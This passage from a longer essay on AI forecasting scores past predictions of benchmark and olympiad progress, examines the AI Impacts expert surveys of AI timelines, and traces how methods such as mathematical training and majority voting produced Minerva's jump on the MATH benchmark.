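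0.18 × 0.33 ≈ 6%

But if one had a bad year, the other probably would too, and the developers of a new model might not test it on MATH. Steinhardt therefore put the chance of no significant progress at about 12%.

Next he listed the improvements that researchers could make to Minerva. If a large company tried, he expected a gain of 21 points, to about 71%. The historical trend gave the same answer after an adjustment. Scores had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, which would add 34.8 points in a year. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a big early jump, so he assumed 60% of the old pace:

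50.3 + 0.6 × 34.8 ≈ 71%

After moving towards the Metaculus forecast, he settled on these percentiles:

| Percentile | 10th | 33rd | 50th | 80th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 55% | 66% | 73% | 84% | 90% |

The result of 69.6% lies between the 33rd and 50th percentiles. Assuming that he spread the probability evenly between those two points, its percentile was:

33 + 17 × (69.6 − 66) ÷ (73 − 66) ≈ 42

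Steinhardt reported the 41st percentile. The small difference presumably comes from the smooth curve he entered on Metaculus, which only approximated these figures.

Steinhardt had put 17% on the seven points between 66% and 73%, or about 2.43% on each point, so his logarithmic score is ln 0.0243, or −3.72. A forecaster who knew only that the record couldn't fall below 50.3%, and spread the probability evenly from there to 100%, would have put 2.01% on each point and scored ln 0.0201, or −3.91. Steinhardt's forecast gave the outcome only 1.2 times as much probability as this one.

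His distribution was almost flat from 50.3% to 84%, so he would have scored between −3.6 and −3.9 for any result in that range. Such a forecast is unlikely to fail badly, but it gives little information about where in the range the result will fall. The question had also become easier, because the record could now rise by only 49.7 points, compared with 93.1 in 2021. Steinhardt acknowledged that two good forecasts were a small sample.

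The wide distribution did make his score less sensitive to disputes over the rules. The paper behind the 69.6% result also reported a method that scored about ten points higher by using a second model to choose among many attempted solutions. Steinhardt disqualified it because it used training data the contest didn't allow. He was both a forecaster and the judge, an arrangement he had called "a bit sketchy" in advance, but this decision didn't help him, since a result of about 80% would have raised his logarithmic score to −3.60.

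Because he had published his reasoning, he could also check whether he was right for the right reasons. Afterwards he estimated how much each source of improvement had contributed:

| Source of improvement | Expected gain in points | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing better among many attempted solutions | 8, perhaps up to 25 | 0 (disqualified) |
| Further training on mathematics | About 5 | −1 |
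| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3–5, perhaps up to 10 | 8 |
| Better balance of model size and training data | 4, if it happened | 4 |
| A larger model | About 2, if it happened | 5 |
| More general training data | Not considered | 2 |

The later estimates add up to 18 points, slightly less than the actual gain of 19.3. They are guesses, because OpenAI had published little about how it trained GPT-4. If they are roughly right, Steinhardt identified most of the important causes but misjudged the size of several, and some of his errors cancelled each other out.

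### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a comparison between AI specialists and superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in various fields. Participants worked through four stages, and the organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, according to Hadshar, who analysed the AI forecasts with the institute, and ChatGPT came out a month later.

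The institute scored the first results in 2025. They included QuALITY, a benchmark that tests whether a system can answer questions about long passages of text, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

| Outcome | Experts on AI | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
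| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts underestimated progress too, but they had no misses at the one-in-twenty threshold, while the superforecasters missed the olympiad result. The three benchmark results also show a bias that can't be seen from misses alone. If the percentages are the chances each group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, a calibrated forecaster's percentages would average about 50% over many questions. The experts' percentages averaged 30% and the superforecasters' averaged 12%.

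The experts' logarithmic scores averaged −1.55 across the four outcomes, compared with −2.60 for the superforecasters. This means that on a typical question, the experts gave the actual outcome nearly three times the probability that the superforecasters did. The advantage is large, but it is based on four related outcomes and perhaps a handful of people, since Hadshar reports that only five to nine AI specialists answered some of the tournament's longer-range AI questions.

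Part of the experts' lead may have come from reading the news sooner. Google published Minerva's results shortly before or after the deadline for the tournament's first stage. At that stage the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, barely above Minerva's score, while the experts' forecasts were much higher. By the final stage the superforecasters had raised theirs, and at least one participant had cited Steinhardt's results as a warning not to underestimate progress.

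In August 2023, before the 2024 results existed, Steinhardt had tried to judge these forecasts by comparing them with the latest Metaculus forecasts. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would pass the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. The chances of passing the experts' 95th percentile were 15% and 30%. He ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and Hypermind. The institute's later figures support his ranking of the experts above the superforecasters. But they also imply that neither score passed either group's 95th percentile, so the superforecasters did less badly than Metaculus had suggested they might.

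Steinhardt's ranking also reversed his view of a year earlier, when he thought experts had done worse than generalists. He suggested that experts willing to register a forecast may be better than most, and that people probably think harder about a formal forecast than about a casual remark. Either explanation would make the registered forecasts a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed.

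Over all 38 resolved questions, the experts' advantage disappeared. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the gap between the tournament's most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations and could have been due to chance. If accuracy follows a bell curve, this is about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile. The four AI outcomes were only about a tenth of the questions, and the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on some others, such as those about climate technology.

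Combining forecasts helped much more than choosing between the groups. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move an average forecaster to roughly the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that this median beat assuming nothing would change, but not that it beat the trend line.

On the benchmarks, whether a mechanical rule did as well as people depended on the rule, so one can't conclude from the 38 questions that such rules are generally as good as people. Assuming no change would have given an error of 43.4 points on MATH in 2022, compared with 37.6 for the contest forecasters, and 19.3 points in 2023, compared with 3.4 for Steinhardt. Trend extrapolation worked well for MMLU, but MATH had hardly any trend to extrapolate before Minerva.

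### The olympiad gold medal

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced that experimental language models had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. OpenAI tested its model under the same conditions as the contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025).

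Christiano and Yudkowsky had published forecasts of this in November 2021, as part of their long disagreement about how smoothly AI would progress. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, records an 8% probability for himself and at least 16% for Yudkowsky that an AI would be able to win gold at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano later treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%. Their forecasts came about a year before the tournament's final ones:

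| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | −1.83 |
| Tournament's AI experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | −2.45 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | −2.53 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | −3.77 |

Yudkowsky did best, although he too thought gold was unlikely. He had given it twice the probability that Christiano had, so their logarithmic scores differ by ln 2, or 0.69. Christiano had called a factor of two one "bit" of credit, and calculated in advance that he would gain only about an eighth of a bit if no AI won gold. He would have gained less because both men expected that outcome, Christiano at 92% and Yudkowsky at 84%.

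The outcome of the bet is only one bit of evidence, so it is a weak guide to whether Christiano or his opponent understands AI better. Christiano described the bet as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, and few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so his argument that progress should be smooth in crowded fields hardly applied.

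Other people had thought gold much more likely. One reader who replied to Christiano in 2022 gave it 30%, and another said their bets had lowered the probability on an online prediction market from 58% to 40%. Early prices in such markets are unreliable, partly because traders don't want to lock up money for years. Still, public estimates in 2022 ranged from about 2% to over 50%, so the medal did not surprise everyone.

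The timing was partly luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had managed. If the fifth problem had been harder, both companies might have missed the gold medal. Christiano had foreseen this kind of luck. He put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four years at 4%, and gave gold a higher probability partly because an AI with four chances would probably get at least one easy set of problems.

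The wording of the question mattered here as well. Christiano had wanted to settle the bet on whether "An AI built before the IMO is able to get a gold", and he repeated that in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the prediction market about the bet. He accepted that the 2025 results met this definition, and the market paid out. The same results did not settle Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), because neither company had released its model as open source.

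The event to which Christiano gave a 4% chance did not happen in 2025 because the models failed on the sixth problem. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems solved all six problems at the next olympiad, in July 2026, and scored 42 out of 42. The event would have happened if the forecast's deadline had been one year later.

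## Reading the long-range timelines of AI researchers

Anyone can now score the MATH and olympiad forecasts, because their deadlines have passed. It is too early to score the most widely quoted AI forecasts, which are about when machines could do everything that human workers do. Readers can still check whether the answers agree with one another, and whether forecasters revised them sensibly when AI improved faster than expected.

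### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at six conferences and journals the year before (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They found email addresses for 92% and offered $50 for taking part. They kept the invitation vague about the subject to avoid mainly attracting people with strong views on it. About 15% of those they reached responded. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Grace and colleagues looked for signs that such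 differences in response rates had distorted the results and found no large effect.

The survey's best-known milestone is high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asked other respondents about the full automation of labour, which arrives when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions concern feasibility rather than adoption.

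Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half gave the number of years until the milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, or of full automation within 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points, producing a smooth curve that rises from zero on the date of the survey towards 100%.

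Finally, they averaged all the curves year by year, much as McAndrew and colleagues did with the vaccine forecasts. The headline date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

### What changed after 2022

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the headline date for HLMI moved by one year, from 2061 to 2060. This change means little, because AI Impacts first reported 2059 for the 2022 survey and later changed it to 2060 after small corrections to its code and data. Over the next fourteen months, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date moved by 13 years.

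| Milestone | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Years away in 2022 | Years away in 2023 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2029 | 2027 | 7 | 4 | 43% |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2060 | 2047 | 38 | 24 | 37% |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 | 142 | 93 | 35% |

The 48-year change for full automation is much larger than the 13-year change for HLMI, but both shortened the remaining time by a little over a third. About one year of each reduction is the time that passed between the surveys.

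Respondents changed their nearer forecasts less. The 2023 survey asked when 39 specific tasks would become feasible, and around 250 people answered for each task. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose, get a machine to do it within a year. Of the 32 tasks that were also in the 2022 survey, 21 had earlier median dates in 2023 and 11 had later ones. If each date had been equally likely to move either way, independently of the others, at least 21 would have moved earlier about 5.5% of the time.

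On average, the predicted dates moved 1.0 year earlier. A task predicted in 2022 to be ten years away would then have been about eight years away in 2023, since a year had also passed.

Most of the 39 tasks had at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. By 2028, respondents expected AI to be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song that listeners could not tell from a popular musician's new work, and download and fine-tune a language model without help. They put a few tasks much further off:

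| Task | Years until a 50% chance, from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 12 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 19 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 27 |

Some of the tasks were already feasible. AI Impacts kept every task from the 2016 survey, whether or not it thought AI had since achieved it. One was to write readable Python code for a simple algorithm, such as sorting a list, which GPT-4 had been able to do since its release in March 2023. Another was to write a high-school history essay that would earn a high grade, which GPT-4 could probably do too. These tasks still received future dates because every fitted curve begins on the day of the survey. The dates partly measure how closely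 respondents had followed recent progress, or how strictly they read the question, so a reader should not score them as forecasts.

### Every task or every occupation

In the 2023 survey, the headline dates for HLMI and full automation are 69 years apart. The two dates should be close, because an occupation consists of tasks and a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap exceeded sixty years in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one sample. The blogger Zvi discussed the 2023 results in *AI Impacts Survey* under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

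Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point out several differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents asked about full automation first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named an occupation likely to be among the last. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, the group closest to their own. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles that the phrase "every task" did not bring to mind.

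Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would adopt AI, although the survey's definition excluded adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* misreads the definition the same way, describing full automation as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability. If specialists reviewing the survey could misread the question, busy respondents probably could too.

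The answers on mathematics contain a smaller contradiction. A machine that does every task better than people should be able to solve long-standing problems in mathematics, since mathematicians sometimes do. But the survey's date for solving such a problem was 2050, three years after its date for HLMI. Different people answered the two questions, so the aggregate forecasts are inconsistent even if each person's answers were not. As with the occupations, the task that respondents considered in isolation got the later date.

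### Asking for a year or for a probability

A change of wording can also shift the forecast date of a single milestone by decades. Adamczewski (2024) published the raw answers to the 2023 survey in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* People asked for a number of years gave median answers of 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI and 20 years for a 50% chance. Those asked for a probability gave median answers of 10% within 10 years and 50% within 40, twice as long in both cases.

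The fitted curves show the same difference. They reach 50% after 17 years for one group and 34 for the other, or in about 2040 and 2057, and the headline date of 2047 is a compromise between them. AI Impacts assigned people at random to large groups, so the wording must account for nearly all of the difference. Nobody knows which wording produces better forecasts, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

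This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year change between surveys, but it doesn't explain that change, because AI Impacts used both wordings in 2022 as well. Even the group with the later estimate in 2023 put HLMI 34 years away, sooner than the combined estimate of 37 years in 2022.

Answers to questions about very unlikely events can be even more sensitive to how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed. But a person who has no settled belief about a distant date has to form an answer on the spot, and will use whatever information is in the question.

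### How much the calculation matters

Adamczewski also recalculated the 2023 results, starting with the curves. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot pass through all three of a respondent's points. One person gave the milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. Adamczewski replaced them with flexible curves that pass through every point, and the overall result hardly changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

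How people's answers are combined makes more difference. Asked for the chance of full automation within 50 years, respondents gave a mean answer of 24.7% but a median of only 10%, because a minority gave high probabilities. Averaging years instead of probabilities would give a useless result. The mean estimate of when full automation would reach a 50% chance was about 784,000 years away, largely because AI Impacts entered "never" as 100 million years.

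Adamczewski used the median, and pooled the answers about tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question:

| Calculation | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, mean of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The recalculated date for full automation is six years earlier than the published 2116.)

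Pooling the forecasts for HLMI and full automation accounts for most of the move from 2047 to 2073. In 2051 the mean curve for HLMI is a little above 50% and the one for full automation is at 20%, so their average is about 36%. By 2110 the average is 65%, so it must pass 50% between those dates, probably in the 2070s, even without switching from the mean to the median.

The median matters more at the far end of the timeline. The pooled mean is still only 65% in 2110, whereas the pooled median reaches 80% by 2103. Some respondents think full automation is centuries away, and each of them lowers the mean, but how far away they put it doesn't affect the median.

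Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement and very low confidence that the median is, so 2073 isn't a correction of 2047. He recommends instead reporting a range, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, along with how much respondents disagreed. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, many gave probabilities close to 0% and many others close to 100%, so an average near the middle represents very few of them.

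The survey is known mostly for the earlier of its two main answers, which were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited it and found that seven gave a date for either one. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and the seventh gave both.

### Different people and the same people

AI Impacts does not follow individuals from one survey to the next. When the headline date moves, either researchers have changed their minds or different researchers have answered. The people in the field also change quickly. In 2023 the median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so many had not started working in it when AI Impacts ran its first survey in 2016.

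The 2022 survey recruited from two conferences and the 2023 survey from six venues. This probably did not cause the 13-year change, because respondents who had published at the original two had very similar opinions to the full sample. A different mix of nationalities probably didn't cause it either. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else, so even replacing all the others with them would have moved the date by only about 11 years. Most of the change was probably a real change of opinion among people publishing in AI, but the surveys cannot show how many individuals changed their minds, or by how much.

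People outside this population gave very different dates. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 among people who chose to take the group's 2025 forecasting survey. The survey's definition of HLMI covered only cognitive tasks, which makes the milestone easier to reach, and people who volunteer for such a survey may well expect fast progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and from models based on computing power. It is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from the definitions and how much from the forecasters without asking both groups the same question.

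The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids one of these problems by returning to the same people. In the summer of 2025 it asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The panel repeated the question nine months later, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the averages:

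| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved almost twice as far as the experts, which narrowed the gap between the groups from 0.36 to 0.17. The superforecasters had also raised their forecasts towards the experts' during the 2022 tournament. Some individual answers changed more than the experts' average did. Although 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Two separate surveys would have shown only the small net change.

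The repeated question was about AI's importance, so the answers don't show whether anyone changed their forecast date for human-level AI. The panel asked about that date only in 2026. It defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

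Reports that quote only "2050" leave out the condition. Allowing for it gives approximately:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The unconditional chance therefore reaches 50% in about 2057. This estimate is rough, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. It is still later than the AI Impacts survey's 2047 date for HLMI, even though HLMI includes physical work and requires machines to do it more cheaply than people. The panel may be more cautious, or its experts may expect majority agreement to lag behind the technology.

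Averages also hide much disagreement. Across all its questions, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

### Was the revision large enough?

After the language-model surprises of 2022 and 2023, researchers had good reason to expect HLMI sooner. They cut their estimate of the remaining time by a little over a third, a large but measured change. The right size for that cut depends on how much more likely the surprises were if HLMI was near than if it was far away, which the surveys did not cover.

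The lack of movement before 2022 is harder to defend. The 2022 survey took place around the time Minerva set its record on MATH, about fourteen months before the October 2023 survey. Much of the evidence that large language models were improving quickly was already public. If the evidence available in late 2023 justified a 13-year change, some of that change should have come earlier. Researchers may have needed to use ChatGPT themselves before they took the published results seriously.

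One long-range forecast can already be compared with events. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions, each with a $1 million reward. OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of them in September 2026, about 28 years before that median.

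The earlier survey had put the date at 2050, so researchers in late 2024 expected to wait slightly longer than those in 2023. The four-year difference could easily be noise, since only a few hundred people answered each such question in 2023. But on this question there is no sign that researchers were still moving their forecasts earlier, even though AI's mathematics scores had continued to rise.

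A median alone does not reveal whether the result was a miss. The 2023 curve for HLMI, which had its median 24 years away, gave a 10% chance within four years. If the 2024 curve for mathematics had the same shape, with its median 30 years away, it would have given a 10% chance within:

30 × 4 ÷ 24 = 5 years

OpenAI published its solution less than two years after the survey. On this assumption, researchers had given a solution that early a probability below 10%, but not necessarily below 5%, the threshold for a miss.

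The panel's experts were closer. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. But their question was easier, because it counted help given to human mathematicians, and they answered it after at least six more months of progress.

Early success in mathematics doesn't necessarily mean that HLMI will come equally early, because mathematics doesn't require robots and a computer can check a proof. HLMI also requires machines that can wire a house, and respondents in 2023 expected those to be 17 years away.

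## Finding the cause of a miss

In late 2024, AI researchers expected machines to need decades to solve a problem as hard as the one that AI solved within two years. The 2021 forecasters expected a MATH score about a quarter of the one Google achieved. Both groups underestimated progress, possibly for different reasons, and the right correction depends on the reason. Studying company budgets will help a forecaster who underestimated spending, but not one who expected the right things and had to enter them in a form that allowed only narrow distributions.

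The causes of the MATH miss are the easiest to separate, because Google's researchers published scores for models with and without most of the changes they had made.

### More money and computing power

Developers improve language models partly by making them larger and training them on more text with more computing power. They track the overall effect through the model's loss, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, averaged over all the pieces of text the model had to predict. A lower loss means better predictions. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes how regularly the loss falls as model size, text and computing power increase together. A developer can therefore estimate in advance how much better a larger model will be overall, which makes a big investment less risky. Ganguli and colleagues expected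 this to encourage more companies to build such models.

Computing power did grow quickly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and Google trained PaLM with 2.5 × 10²⁴. PaLM came out less than two years after GPT-3 and used eight times as many operations. More recently, forecasters have also underestimated AI companies' revenue, which helps to pay for computing power. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had already reached $100 billion by July.

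Still, this growth explains very little of the MATH miss. PaLM scored 8.8% on MATH, compared with the old record of 6.9%. A forecaster who knew PaLM's exact size in 2021 but foresaw no better methods should have predicted about 9%, which is lower than the contest's forecast of 12.7%.

Much the same is true of MMLU. DeepMind's Gopher model scored 60%, already above the 57.1% forecast for June 2022, with only about 1.6 times as much computing power as GPT-3. Chinchilla, which was a quarter of Gopher's size but trained on more text, then raised the record to 67.5% with roughly the same computing power.

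### How Minerva reached 50%

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe how they made Minerva by training PaLM further on 38.5 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of mathematical writing, about half from web pages and half from scientific papers. They took care to preserve the formulas, which ordinary cleaning of web pages tends to remove.

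They also had the model write out its working. Each prompt began with four solved problems, which the model imitated by reasoning step by step before answering. The model predicted each new step from text that included the steps it had already written.

The last ingredient was majority voting. The largest model attempted every problem 64 times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and the researchers took the most common final answer. This helps because correct attempts tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes can lead to many different ones.

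Lewkowycz and colleagues did this with models of three sizes, measured by the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. These are their MATH scores:

| Model | 8 billion parameters | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 1.5% | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| Minerva (PaLM after further training on mathematics) | 14.1% | 27.6% | 33.6% |
| Minerva with majority voting | 25.4% | 43.4% | 50.3% |

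The record rose by 43.4 points. Training on mathematics accounts for 24.8 of them and voting for 16.7. The other 1.9 are the difference between PaLM and the old record. The table doesn't show the separate effect of step-by-step answers, because PaLM apparently received the same solved examples.

Even the smallest Minerva model scored 25.4% with voting, twice the contest's forecast. Foreseeing only the methods would have brought a forecaster much closer to the result than foreseeing only the model's size.

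Could a forecaster have foreseen the methods? The contest stopped taking entries at the end of September 2021, so the dates matter:

| Ingredient | Public precedent | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on specialised text | Codex, OpenAI's programming model | July 2021 |
| Many attempts at each problem | Codex | July 2021 |
| Step-by-step answers | Papers on "scratchpads" and "chain of thought" | November 2021 and January 2022 |
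| Majority voting on language models' answers | A paper on "self-consistency" | March 2022 |
| A 540-billion-parameter model | PaLM | April 2022 |

Two of the five were public in time. A careful forecaster could have reasoned that what had worked for programming might work for mathematics, but would have had to guess the rest. By June 2022 only the mathematical dataset was still unknown to outsiders, and Lewkowycz and colleagues call it the main novelty of their work. The claim that Minerva came without warning is therefore much weaker for June 2022 than for September 2021.

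The record was also misleading. The 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had introduced in 2019, and few people had tried to beat it. When Lewkowycz and colleagues tested OpenAI's latest public model, davinci-002, under the same conditions as Minerva, it scored 19.1%. Anyone with access to that model could have nearly tripled the record before Google published Minerva's results.

A surprising score can also be an error, for instance if the test questions were in the training data. Lewkowycz and colleagues took 100 problems that the middle-sized Minerva had solved confidently, searched for them in the mathematical web pages in the training data, and found none. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems and saw no clear drop in accuracy. In a sample of correct answers, they estimated that about 8% rested on faulty reasoning. These checks are small, but they make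 it unlikely that memorised answers explain much of a 43-point rise.

### Measuring progress in log-odds

Some forecasters had a reasonable idea of the pace of progress but measured it on the wrong scale. Todd, whose forecasts made in 2025 were too slow, gives this as one reason. Someone who extrapolates in percentage points will treat a rise from 2% to 4% like a rise from 10% to 12%, when it is closer to a rise from 10% to 20%.

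The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. For the rise from 2% to 4%, the gain is:

ln(0.04 ÷ 0.96) − ln(0.02 ÷ 0.98) = −3.18 + 3.89 = 0.71

| Rise in score | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 6.9% to 50.3% (MATH, to June 2022) | 43.4 | 2.61 |
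| 50.3% to 69.6% (MATH, to June 2023) | 19.3 | 0.82 |

The log-odds scale suits benchmarks because their scores often follow an S-shaped curve. Nearly all the questions are too hard for a weak model, so its score barely moves as it improves. The score rises fastest when many questions are close to the limit of the model's ability, and rises slowly again when only the hardest are left. Log-odds turn the logistic curve, the most common curve of this kind, into a straight line.

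The choice makes a large difference over several years. Suppose a benchmark score was 2% last year and is 4% now. Adding two percentage points a year gives 14% in five years, while adding 0.71 a year in log-odds gives 60%.

Log-odds do not help when there is no trend to continue. The MATH record gained 2.61 in log-odds over about 15 months, and another year at that rate would have taken it to 89%. The actual score was 69.6%, so this forecast was worse than extrapolating in percentage points, which gives roughly 85%. Most of the 2.61 came from one paper that combined several new methods, and nobody had reason to expect an equally effective combination the next year.

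Guessing also distorts the scale. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses at random scores 25% on average. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by subtracting the chance score and dividing by the gap between chance and 100%. A score of 30% becomes (30 − 25) ÷ 75, or about 7%, and 60% becomes about 47%. A few questions in most benchmarks have wrong or ambiguous official answers, so the curve may level off below 100%.

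### Checking the reasons as well as the result

Steinhardt's forecast for June 2023 was close to the result, but a forecast can be close even when the reasoning behind it is bad. He therefore compared the gains he had listed in advance with his later estimates of where the 18 points came from.

Steinhardt had to base most of these estimates on indirect evidence. OpenAI's researchers had trained GPT-4 on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, far fewer than the 26 billion Google used for the largest Minerva, so he subtracted one point. He added points because GPT-4 was probably larger than Minerva (5 points), better balanced between size and data (4 points), and trained on more text (2 points). The researchers had also trained GPT-4 on its own correct solutions, written out one step per line. They did this only to make the steps easier to separate, but a similar technique had raised another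 model's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 74% to 82%. He therefore attributed the remaining 8 points to this training.

The comparison with his original list is sobering. Taking the middle of each range, the gains he had listed would have added up to 23 points if all of them had happened, which is only 5 more than the total he later estimated. But the errors on the individual items add up to 23 points:

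8 (choosing among attempts) + 6 (training on mathematics) + 4 (step-by-step reasoning) + 0 (balance) + 3 (size) + 2 (more text) = 23

Steinhardt overestimated two items by 14 points in total and underestimated three by 9, so most of the error cancelled out. He had allowed 2 points for model size and training text, which contributed 7. A forecaster who checked only the final score would have missed these separate errors. Steinhardt learned from them that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respects, and that developers usually increase the training text along with the model's size.

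He had listed better step-by-step reasoning, which he later estimated contributed most, but he deserves only partial credit for it. He was thinking mainly of better prompts, and the gain probably came from extra training. His reasoning about MMLU held up better. He had predicted that general improvements to language models would matter most, and GPT-4 set the record without any special training for the test.

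This kind of check works only if the forecaster writes down the causes beforehand, because afterwards it is easy to find a story in which every reason was sound. An item for causes not yet thought of also helps, since Steinhardt's list had no entry for more text.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Some misses may be nobody's fault, if new abilities appear in large models without any trace in smaller ones. Ganguli and colleagues argued in February 2022 that a model's overall loss is predictable but its particular skills are not. They compared this to the weather, since seasonal averages are easier to predict than the temperature on a given day. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion version managed 8% and the 175-billion version 80%.

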